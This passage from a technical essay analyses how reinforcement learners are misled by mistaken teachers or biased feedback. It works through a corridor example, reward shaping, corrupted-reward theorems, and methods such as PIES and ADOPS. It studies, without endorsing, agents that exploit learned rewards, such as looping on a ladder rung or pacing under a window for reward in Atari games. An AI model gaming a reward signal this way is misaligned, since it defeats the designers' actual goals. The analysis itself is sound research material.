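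Plisnier and colleagues rely on worked examples to argue that policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can ignore wrong advice. In one example, a learner in state 1 can take 1 point or move to state 2, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. In state 2, the adviser forces it to take the action that loses 10. A Q-learner keeps moving to state 2 because it updates its estimates as if it will take the best action there. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning, updates from the action that the learner actually takes next, so it values the move at −10 and takes the 1 point instead. A policy-gradient learner also takes the 1 point.

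The mirror teacher from the previous section could trap a Q-learner in this way if it forced moves at positions 5 and 6. A Q-learner that had once found the 20 points would keep walking to position 5, where the teacher would turn it back, until it ran out of moves. A SARSA learner would learn that the teacher blocked the route and would take the 3 points at the distractor, the most it could get while the teacher controlled those positions.

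In the other example the adviser only suggests. There are two actions, worth 1 point and 0, and the advice gives the better one a weight of 0.01 and the worse one 0.99. The learner multiplies these weights by its own probabilities. If it keeps a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the worse action for the sake of exploration, it ends up taking that action about 9 per cent of the time. With a probability of 1 in 10, it takes the worse action about 92 per cent of the time. A policy-gradient learner can escape because its own probability for the worse action can fall to zero, and multiplying that by the advice's weight still gives zero.

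The learner can escape this way only if it has found the better action. When it has a single choice to make, it will soon find an action that it takes 1 per cent of the time. But in the corridor, a learner with no preference of its own that followed 99-to-1 advice to go left would reach position 7 before position 0 only about once in 9.5 billion attempts.

Weaker advice leaves the learner much more room to explore. In a later paper, *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on one five-room grid and used it to advise a new learner on a second grid, where two doors on the route had moved. They softened the advice by adding 1 to every probability, so it could favour one action over another by at most 2 to 1. The new learner ignored the outdated parts and learned much faster than a learner without advice. In the corridor, odds of 2 to 1 in favour of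 left give the learner about a 1 in 42 chance of reaching position 7, compared with 1 in 60,000 at 9 to 1.

In the same experiment, one learner went directly from the first grid to the second and continued training. By then its choices were almost deterministic, and it had great difficulty adjusting to the moved doors, even though nobody was giving it bad advice at that stage. A learner that has learned a teacher's mistake could be stuck in the same way long after the teacher stops giving advice.

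*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a more direct case of misplaced trust. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit marked locations in a certain order, and during training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the locations in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The test came after training, so it shows how strongly a habit of following can persist, but not how long a learner would take to unlearn it.

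### Why an easy payoff holds the learner

The corridor's distractor is harder to leave because it gives a reward. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimate for "left from 2" was −0.5 after one trip to position 0 and 0.25 after two. After the first trip, the untried step right still has an estimate of 0, so a learner that followed its estimates would go right next. If the teacher persuades it to go left again, it prefers left from then on without any encouragement. If position 0 gave no reward, the estimate for left would have stayed below 0 and the learner would have preferred to go right.

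Random exploration frees the learner from the trap only slowly. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, the learner steps right 5 per cent of the time wherever left has the higher estimate. Once its estimates for positions 1 to 4 have settled, it reaches position 5 in only about 1 attempt in 6,900.

Some test environments deliberately include a small misleading reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a grid of rooms with the goal in the top right corner. One version also has a "distractor" state in the bottom left room that gives a reward of 0.01, so researchers can study its effect with no teacher involved.

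Learners that improve their policy through small changes face a related problem. Suppose the learner steps right with the same probability at every position. The table gives its average return for several probabilities, counting only the task reward and ignoring the move limit.

| Probability of stepping right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

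"Always left" is a local optimum. Any small change to this policy lowers the return, although a large enough change would raise the return from 3 to 15. A learner that steps right only some of the time wanders, loses reward on the extra moves and rarely reaches the far end.

The return is lowest at a probability of about 0.44. A learner that starts at 0.5 is just above that point, so if it follows the task reward in small steps, it will move towards position 15. But if a teacher first pushes the probability below 0.44, small improvements in the task reward will lead the learner to position 0, even after the teacher stops teaching.

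COACH is guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum, so a learner that always goes left would keep doing so even with exact feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact feedback, and that real trainers estimate the policy by watching the learner. The guarantee also takes the trainer's goal as given, so if the trainer has position 0 in mind, the algorithm can converge as guaranteed and still fail at the task.

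Human feedback can pull a learner back towards familiar places even when the trainer knows the goal. Knox and Stone asked people to train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. One version of the robot updated its value estimates for the whole maze many times per step. The other mostly updated estimates for places it could reach soon, as Q-learning and many other common methods do. On average, the first version took 93 steps to reach the water for the first time, and the second took 272.

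Knox and Stone suspect that the cause was a combination of mostly positive feedback and initial estimates of 0. The robot rated places it had visited above places it had not, so it went back to them. It then stayed away from the cells near the water, where the trainer could not praise it as a result. When a teacher praises the distractor, the teacher's intentions and this tendency to return to visited places both lead the learner to the distractor.

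### When praise pays for going in circles

The corridor teacher's praise and criticism are equal in size, so if the learner steps right and then left, they cancel and the learner loses 2 points on the detour. Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing the best policy, turns this cancellation into a general rule. Suppose instead that the teacher praises steps left and says nothing about steps right. The same detour now earns h − 2 points. If h is greater than 2 and there is no limit on moves, the learner can repeat the detour forever and eventually collect more points than any prize at either end would give.

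The 20-move limit caps the gain from stepping back and forth but does not remove the incentive to do it. Doing so for a whole episode earns 10h − 20 points. At h = 4 that is 20 points, compared with 15 for walking straight to the true goal and 11 for walking straight to the distractor. Without the limit, a teacher with the correct goal could create the same loop by praising every step to the right and never criticising a step to the left.

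People tend to praise learners more than they criticise them. Knox and Stone looked at 46 trainers from earlier studies of Tetris and mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they criticised even though their learners could not clear ten lines in a game.

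Knox and Stone call a repeatable loop with a positive total reward a "positive circuit". Its value to the learner depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, the value is infinite. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is still worth about 50. At γ = 0, as in TAMER, the learner considers only the next label, so it has no reason to plan a loop.

To test this, they took models of the feedback that 19 people had given in the mountain-car task and trained new learners to maximise the predicted feedback. With γ at 1, all 19 learners got the worst possible score, failing to reach the top within 400 steps. With γ at 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 received higher total predicted feedback per episode with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. The trainers had taught a learner with γ at 0, so they had no chance to adapt their feedback to one that planned ahead.

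In a second experiment, 42 people trained the maze robot with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success became less common as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Giving more criticism than praise did not reliably prevent these circuits, since half of the trainers who did so still created one. One trainer noticed the problem, remarking that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

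They addressed this by making the task continuous. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and training carried on, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Performance was then similar for every γ below 1.

That remedy would make the problem worse with the corridor teacher. If the learner returns to position 2 after reaching either end, the better direction in the long run is the one with the higher return per move. With equal praise and criticism again, going left earns (3 + 2h)/2 = 1.5 + h per move, and going right earns (15 − 5h)/5 = 3 − h. The learner now prefers the distractor once h exceeds 0.75, rather than 1.71 as before, because it can repeat the short trip more often.

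Advice can also create loops. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. Without advice, the agent learned to play almost perfectly. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. Up was the right direction, but the rule rewarded climbing rather than reaching the baby, so the agent got stuck climbing down the ladder in order to climb up again.

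The learner probably gets trapped because Q-learning passes value backwards, so an inflated value for climbing also raises the estimated value of moves that lead back to the ladder, such as a step down.

Golivand and colleagues also compared the learned behaviour with three rules for playing well written by the language model GPT-5. Agents with no advice, only reward shaping, or only the ladder advice followed all three rules, while an agent with both followed two. Since the ladder advice had caused the loop, this score does not seem to detect the loop.

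*Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020) reports a similar result with a simulated teacher whose feedback was added to the reward. Several feedback schemes helped, but one that gave positive feedback for the teacher's preferred action caused "severe problems for learning". A loop of actions that earned the learner more reward than it lost would explain this, although the scheme also gave negative feedback.

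Learned reward functions can have the same flaw when they reward being close to success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) revisits Atari experiments from 2018 by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function rewarded reaching the top rung, which the agent could do repeatedly, so it stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent walked left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, earning learned reward but no points in the game. In both cases, the agent stayed at a place on the way to the real goal because the learned reward function kept rewarding it there.

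### Signs of a trapped learner

If the teacher's approval rises while the task return stays flat, the learner may be trapped. As the corridor learner learns to follow its teacher, criticism disappears and every move earns praise, but the return stays at 3. With a good teacher, the return should rise along with approval. Where rewards are rare, a flat return alone is weak evidence of a trap, because the return stays flat until the first success. Good early performance doesn't rule out a trap either, since learners in the mountain-car experiment with γ at 1 performed well for a while and then fell quickly to the worst possible score.

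A record of visited states can show whether the learner has any basis for its preference. In Knox and Stone's maps of the maze robot's estimates, distant cells were still at their initial value of 0 because the robot had never updated them. A learner that has solved its task also stops visiting most states, so neglect alone is not a fault. The corridor learner's neglect of position 7 is a fault because the learner has hardly ever been there. When a learner is caught in a loop, a few states account for most of the visits and episodes keep running to the limit.

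Pausing the feedback can distinguish these cases. Under reward shaping with h at 2, a pause makes the right-hand route the best again, and a learner that still explores enough to reach position 7 will in time go back to it. If the learner then returns to the distractor when the feedback resumes, the labels are outweighing the task reward. If the pause changes nothing, the learner may have too little experience of the better route, which a pause alone won't provide. With a good teacher, a pause may lower the learner's return instead. In their 2018 experiment, Plisnier and colleagues stopped the simulated human rewards after 10,000 punishments from a teacher that knew the right route, and the learner's performance fell slightly before levelling off.

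## Checking whether recovery is possible at all

Pausing the feedback helps only if the learner has another source of information about the goal. If a corridor learner never sees the task reward, it has only the teacher's labels, and it cannot discover through more exploration or better statistics that those labels point to the wrong end.

### The same feedback in two corridors

In a hypothetical second corridor, the prizes are swapped, so position 0 gives a reward of 20 and position 7 gives a reward of 5. The teacher's labels and everything else stay the same, so the teacher is correct in this corridor.

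| | Original corridor | Swapped corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's label for a step left | + | + |
| Teacher's label for a step right | − | − |
| Return for walking straight left | 3 | 18 |
| Return for walking straight right | 15 | 0 |
| Loss from choosing left | 12 | 0 |
| Loss from choosing right | 0 | 18 |

Suppose the learner knows that it is in one of these two corridors but sees only its position and the labels. Any walk it takes will look the same in both. Each label is equally probable in both corridors, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. The odds of 19 to 1 in the earlier calculation depended on an assumed 5 per cent rate of misconceptions. That rate describes teachers in general, and the learner could not have worked it out from this teacher's labels.

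The learner can still limit the damage. If it walks straight left with probability p and straight right otherwise, it loses 12p points per episode on average in the original corridor and 18(1 − p) in the swapped one. Raising p increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

12p = 18(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6

The learner does best in the worst case by going left 60 per cent of the time, and it then loses 7.2 points per episode in either corridor.

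No other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Suppose the learner starts in the original corridor with probability 0.6 and in the swapped one with probability 0.4. Walking left then loses 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points on average, and walking right loses 0.4 × 18 = 7.2. Turning round on the way only adds moves, and failing to reach either end forfeits the prize. Every policy therefore loses at least 7.2 points on average, and its worst-case loss is at least as large as its average loss.

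By comparison, a learner that always obeys loses 12 points per episode in the original corridor, and one that tosses a coin loses 9 in the swapped corridor. Mixing the two walks is better than either, but the learner still doesn't recover, because its loss per episode never shrinks. After 1,000 episodes, it has lost about 7,200 points in total.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a general approach of this kind. When feedback leaves a set of rewards equally plausible, their method maximises performance under the worst reward in the set. The resulting behaviour depends on how performance is defined. A corridor learner that maximised its worst-case return, instead of minimising its worst-case loss, would go left half the time and average 9 points in either corridor.

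A learner willing to guess how often teachers are wrong would not mix at all. It would go left unless it put the chance of a misconception above 60 per cent. If that chance is 5 per cent, obeying loses only 0.6 points per episode on average across all such teachers. But the learner in the original corridor, whose teacher does have the misconception, would lose 12 points every episode by following this sensible rule.

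### When any reward could be corrupt

The two corridors are a small case of a general theorem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner whose only information about its goal is a reward signal that may be wrong. A TAMER learner, which ignores task reward, is in much the same position. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. The learner's regret is how much less true reward it gets than a learner that knows the true rewards.

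The theorem makes two strong assumptions: every assignment of true rewards to states is possible, and so is every corruption function. Under these assumptions, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. A state with true reward r in one has true reward 1 − r in the other, but the mirror world's corruption function undoes the change, so the learner observes the same rewards in both and behaves the same way. If it collects G points of true reward in t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other.

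Let M be the most any learner could collect in the first world and m the least. The most any learner could collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is the most any learner could lose in the first world, choosing the first world to make M − m as large as possible completes the proof.

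Choosing the wrong straight walk loses 12 points in one corridor and 18 in the other. If it lost 18 in both, the same calculation would give a 50/50 mixture and a loss of 9, half the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily, the observed reward has no real connection with the true one. They are more interested in which restrictions help, and limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough. In one class of worlds they construct, at most two states are corrupt, the learner can move anywhere, and high rewards are common. Even there, a learner that reasons about possible corruption can settle on a state that looks best but has the lowest true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, it loses 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1.

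It helps if the learner can find out about a state's reward from somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose that there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and that at most one of them distorts what the learner observes while it is there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees A's reward only at A and B's only at B. If it observes 0 at A and 1 at B, three of the four possible combinations of true rewards remain. If it can instead observe both rewards from each state, and the two states give the same answers, those answers must be right, because a wrong answer would mean that both states distort what it observes.

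More generally, suppose at most q states distort observations. The learner can work out every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, a majority of which must then be correct. A robot might meet the first condition if people carefully evaluate its behaviour in the laboratory. It might meet the second by learning from stories, which can describe almost any situation and can be heard or read almost anywhere.

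The result is designed for faulty sensors, which distort what the learner observes in particular places, whereas a teacher who is wrong about the goal is wrong about it everywhere. The corridor teacher is wrong at all six positions where it comments, so a majority vote would need more than 12 places to observe from, but the corridor has only eight. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions a learner cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

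They also offer a partial defence for learners without richer information. The learner picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, and the environment is as easy as in their construction, this "quantilising" learner loses at most about 0.06 points per step. If three quarters are corrupt, the same formula allows a loss of 0.98, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against a teacher who is wrong about most states.

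### Why maximising the wrong signal costs more every day

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result about learners that maximise biased feedback. In their model, each evaluator reports the true reward plus a systematic bias and some random noise. If the action with the best feedback differs from the action that is truly best, they show that a learner with low regret on the feedback must have true regret that grows in proportion to time:

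true regret after T choices ≥ TΔ − O(√(T ln T))

Here Δ is the true value lost each time the learner picks the action with the best feedback. The last term, which accounts for the choices made while learning, grows more slowly than T.

Reward shaping in the corridor fits this model if the learner sees only the sum of the task reward and the labels. In a simplified version, each episode is a single choice between the two straight walks. With praise worth h = 2 points, a walk to the right appears to earn 2 points less than a walk to the left, although it truly earns 12 more. If the learner's total regret on the observed signal is 300 after 10,000 episodes, it can have gone right at most 150 times. It must then have gone left at least 9,850 times, losing 12 points of true reward each time, so its true regret is at least 118,200.

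The proof has the same steps. A standard learning algorithm's observed regret grows no faster than √(T ln T). Each time the algorithm chooses an action other than the one with the best feedback, it adds at least a fixed amount to that regret, so such choices must be rare. The rest of the time it chooses the action with the best feedback, and each of those choices adds Δ to its true regret.

The result follows almost directly from its premise. Ghasemi and Crowley assume that the best action according to the feedback is the wrong one, so any learner that comes to choose that action nearly every time will nearly always be wrong. But biased feedback alone does not guarantee that the premise holds. At h = 1, though the corridor teacher is still wrong about every move, going right earns more even with the labels added, so the walk that looks best is the best one and the proposition does not apply.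 The paper's description of this failure as "a structural inevitability" for standard learners in social settings is therefore stronger than the proof supports.

Unlike the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which covers every learner, this proposition covers only learners that maximise the biased signal. A learner that goes left 60 per cent of the time does not maximise it, but without new information its true loss also grows in proportion to time, at 7.2 points per episode instead of 12.

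### Why behaviour does not separate wants from errors

Even if the learner studies the teacher instead of the corridor, the teacher's behaviour alone is not enough to determine what the teacher wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

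Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. A more troubling example negates both the planner p and the reward function R. The planner −p acts on any reward function as p would act on its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. In the corridor, the same labels could come from a teacher who wants the learner at position 0 and labels moves competently, or from one who wants it at position 7 and gets every label backwards.

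More observation does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simpler explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and adding two minus signs barely lengthens that program.

A learner that has to act on R must choose between the two explanations, because they send it to opposite ends of the corridor, although it could use either if it only had to predict the teacher's next label. Two cancelling minus signs can also be added to any theory in physics, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless there, but both versions of a physical theory make the same predictions, so it rarely matters which one a physicist uses.

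Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than some absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. Their support for this is weaker, because they argue only that human biases take a great deal of information to describe, which may be true even if the sensible explanation is also the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The minus-sign argument does not depend on this conjecture.

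Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how the ambiguity can arise without any strange planners. Alice will lose only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would help to separate these explanations, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even this inference relies on assumptions about people.

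*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a person who learns from experience but misperceives it. The person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, while an AI system sees the choices but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the person mistakes every success for a failure and every failure for a success. That person will choose exactly like someone with accurate perception whose options succeed 20 and 80 per cent of the time, provided that both start with the same expectations and follow the same rule for choosing. However long the AI system watches, it can do no better than guess at random which of the two it is watching. The proof covers any fixed rates of misperception.

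People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are mistaken all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a small set of these assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

Some evidence supports this hope. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes that people plan towards what they want but may have false beliefs and weigh the near future too heavily. Within that model, it infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from a person's moves in a small grid world. Several explanations often fit the same few moves.

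Assuming less about a person's biases can also hurt performance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests a method that learns how a person plans from data, without specifying the bias in advance. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the method required an approximate planner, and the approximation reduced performance far more than learning the bias improved it. The paper recommends a compromise that uses what is known about human biases.

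If the corridor learner assumes that teachers are usually right, the tie breaks in favour of position 0, which is the wrong answer in the original corridor. If it instead assumes that teachers want it to reach the larger prize but may be mistaken about where it is, the tie remains, but the teacher's beliefs become something it can investigate. Methods that infer those beliefs start from assumptions of this kind.

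### What can break the tie

New information can break the tie only if it is more likely in one corridor than in the other. Five kinds of information could do this, but each must be independent of the teacher's mistake in a particular way.

- A task reward must be independent of the teacher's belief about the goal. A learner that knows it is in one of the two corridors can walk left once and see whether the prize is 5 or 20. This costs it at most 12 points, once, which is less than two episodes of the 60/40 policy. If it does not know the possible prizes, it has to visit both ends. A reward that the teacher enters by hand, or that a programmer wrote from the same wrong instructions, is just another label.

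- A second source must have formed its view of the goal separately. Suppose that two teachers each have a 5 per cent chance of a misconception and both point left. If they formed their beliefs independently, and the two ends were equally likely to begin with, the odds on position 0 are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. If both read the same instructions, the odds are still 19 to 1. If the second teacher points right, the odds return to even, and the learner knows only that one of them is wrong.

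- Spot checks of verifiable facts must be independent of the teacher, and they must also test something that the teacher's mistake affects. Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy, Epistemic Source Alignment, gives less weight to evaluators who disagree with occasional checks. In their grid world, the biased evaluators praised a worthless "candy" square and also understated the danger of lava. The check measured only the lava. Evaluators who were honest about lava and wrong only about candy would have passed it. A correction learned from checks also has to remain valid where nobody can check. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) estimates a teacher model's bias on tasks with verifiable answers and then trains a student model on tasks without them. Its guarantee includes an error term for how poorly the correction fits the unchecked tasks.

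- Knowledge of what the teacher could see must come from something other than the teacher's labels or confidence, such as a record of where the teacher's camera was pointing. If the camera never showed position 7, the learner has a reason to discount the teacher's opinion of it, but no evidence yet about what is there. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is biased only in certain contexts, and claims that a learner told which contexts these are can recover by taking a majority vote of the labels there. As Gaikwad defines the two possible environments, however, the better action and the direction of the bias seem to switch together. The labels would then be the same in both, as they are in the two corridors, and the learner would also need to know which way the bias runs.

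- A different question to the same teacher must have an answer that does not depend on the false belief. Asking "Which end is the goal?" produces the same mistake as the labels. Suppose that the true goal is a charging dock at position 7, and that the teacher thinks the dock is at position 0. Asked what the learner should find at the goal, the teacher will say "a charging dock", and a learner that can recognise one can check both ends. Biechy and colleagues test a person in a comparable way, by making a chosen option fail many times in a row. Someone with accurate perception gives up on it, while someone whose confidence makes them discount failures keeps choosing it. The test works because this bias depends on what the person already believes. It can fail when the misperception is fixed, for example when a person overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly, because that person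 gives up on the option too.

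## Keeping the task reward in charge

A correct task reward can break the tie between the two corridors, but only if it determines the learner's final choice. A learner could ensure this by ignoring the teacher altogether, but it would then learn much more slowly than it could have when the teacher is right. Several methods aim to use the teacher's signal to speed up learning while still letting the task reward determine the final policy.

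### Praise that the learner has to pay back

The oldest of these methods, potential-based shaping, comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a series of moves, most of these amounts cancel. With γ at 1, as in the corridor, moving from position 2 to 3 to 4 adds Φ(3) − Φ(2) and then Φ(4) − Φ(3), which sum to Φ(4) − Φ(2). In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, discounting shrinks the last potential to zero. The shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return from the starting state s₀, so it cannot change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma points out that single moves around a loop may still earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

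Episodes in the corridor end, so the learner keeps the change in potential between its first and last positions. If praise is worth h points, the teacher's labels are exactly what the formula gives for Φ(s) = h(7 − s), a potential that falls from 7h at position 0 to zero at position 7. Starting from position 2, where the potential is 5h, the learner gains 2h by finishing on the left and loses 5h by finishing on the right. The distractor wins once this 7h difference exceeds the 12 points by which the true goal is better, so the threshold for h is 12/7, as before.

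The remedy is to make the potential zero wherever an episode can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next move, so the final state's potential is never subtracted. In the corridor, only Φ(0) has to change, from 7h to zero. The learner still earns h for stepping from position 2 to 1, but then loses 6h when it steps into position 0.

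| | Straight left | Straight right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 3 | 15 |
| Shaping from the labels as given | 2h | −5h |
| Total at h = 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Shaping with zero potential at both ends | −5h | −5h |
| Total at h = 2 | −7 | 5 |

The true goal is now 12 points better for any value of h. To apply the remedy, the designer needs to know where episodes end, but not which ending is right.

The 20-move limit also ends the episode. A learner that steps back and forth until time runs out and finishes at position 2 loses 20 points of task reward and nothing in shaping, while one that walks straight right earns 15 − 5h in total. If h is above 7, running out of time scores higher, unless the designer also deducts the leftover potential at the time limit.

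Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes some guidance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that if the only reward is at the goal, every episode that misses the goal then gets the same return. It therefore allows nonzero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee for faster learning. With a teacher who may be wrong about the goal, that would bring back the 7h bonus for ending at the distractor.

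Even with the guarantee, the labels affect how the learner gets to the best policy. Bahrpeyma describes Wiewiora's 2003 result that an ε-greedy Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves just like an unshaped one whose estimates start at Φ(s) instead of zero. At h = 2, the corridor learner starts as if position 1 were worth 12 points and position 6 only 2. Under the best policy these positions are worth 14 and 19, and the starting estimates rank all six positions in reverse. The learner will tend to go left at first, and the guarantee does not limit how long it takes to turn round.

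### Turning any advice into a potential

Many labels do not fit a potential at all. Those of a teacher who praises steps left and ignores steps right, for example, reward going back and forth, which no potential can do. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, or DPBA, to handle advice of any form. The learner keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), which it updates as SARSA updates Q-values, but from the advice with its sign reversed. It then adds to the task reward

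F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

where t counts time steps. The reversed sign has a purpose. Once the table settles, each entry equals minus the advice plus the discounted next entry, so F equals the advice itself. The learner receives the teacher's reward in full, in a form that seemed to carry the old guarantee.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the guarantee does not hold. Because the potential now depends on the action, shaping lowers each action's value by its own Φₜ(s, a), which the learner has to add back before comparing actions. The original proof used the starting value, Φ₀, instead of Φₜ. Since the table starts at zero, there seemed to be nothing to add back, but this is true only at the first step.

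In the corridor, Φ settles at −2h for a learner that walks left from position 2 and at 5h for one that walks right. The shaped values are 3 + 2h and 15 − 5h, the same totals as under ordinary reward shaping, so DPBA shifts the best policy to the distractor at the same value of h.

The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice, so they did not expose the error. Behboudian and colleagues tested harmful advice in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that gave 1 point for each move away from it. Over 50 runs, DPBA did not settle on the best route, even when they raised the initial rate of random actions from 10 per cent to 30 or 50. A corrected version, which adds Φₜ back, did settle on that route. The adviser in this test keeps the learner away from the goal but offers no rival prize, so the test resembles only half of the corridor problem.

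With good advice, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. This is due to a time lag, because the learner adds back the newest Φ but earned its shaping rewards from older ones. Suppose that the adviser gives 1 point for an action that ends the episode and earns no task reward, and that the learning rates are 0.2 for Q and 0.1 for Φ. The first time the learner takes the action, Q and Φ both start at zero, so F is zero and Q stays at zero, while Φ falls to −0.1. The action now scores Q + Φ = −0.1, which is worse than the zero score of an action the learner has never tried. After the second time, Q is 0.02, Φ is −0.19 and the score is −0.17. Eventually Q settles at 1 and Φ at −1, and the score returns to zero.

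Praise thus counts against an action at first and later has no effect. A learner in the corridor would initially avoid the steps its teacher praises. That happens to help there, but the learner would avoid a good teacher's recommendations too.

### Letting the advice fade

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps the advice out of the reward:

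1. The learner updates one table of values, Q, from the task reward alone.
2. It updates a separate table, Φ, from the advice alone, adding up future advice as Q adds up future reward.
3. To choose the best action, it takes the one with the highest Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ starts at 1.
4. After each episode, it lowers ξ by 1/C, where C is a constant, until ξ reaches zero.

After C episodes, the learner acts on Q alone, and Q needs no correction because it never contained any advice. In the two-by-two grid, PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser, and with a good adviser it learned slightly faster than an unadvised learner. The gain from good advice was clearer in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

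If a corridor learner knew both straight walks, Q would favour the right by 12 points and the advice would favour the left by 7h. At h = 2, the learner would turn right as soon as ξ fell below 6/7, which happens in the ninth episode if C is 50. But when ξ reaches zero, a learner that has only followed its teacher has no record of the 20 points on the right, and random exploration will rarely take it that far. Bahrpeyma therefore classes PIES among methods that recover the best policy only in the limit.

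The designer also has to choose C. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values in the small grid and kept the best for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. They acknowledge that they set the speed according to the quality of the advice. But a designer who knew that the teacher had the wrong goal could switch the teacher off. Without that knowledge, the designer must choose between a small C, which wastes most of a good teacher's help, and a large C, which lets a mistaken teacher guide the learner for longer.

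Fading out the guidance can also do harm. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, applied PIES to Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are so rare that learners need help to find any. The extra signal was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, not a teacher's feedback, and its weight fell to zero halfway through training. The learner did well at first, but its performance dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. It finished with a lower score than a learner that kept the bonus throughout, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Removing the bonus ensured that the learner was training on the game's own reward, but left it further from the best policy for that reward than it had been earlier.

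Their own method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus and adjusts it only where it would change which actions are better. The learner estimates the value of the task reward and of the bonus separately. If the task reward alone makes an action worse than the learner's current behaviour, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep that action worse overall. If the task reward makes the action at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary. All the versions they tested scored significantly higher than PIES, and one that phased in the adjustments also beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038).

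### Choosing whom to follow, one episode at a time

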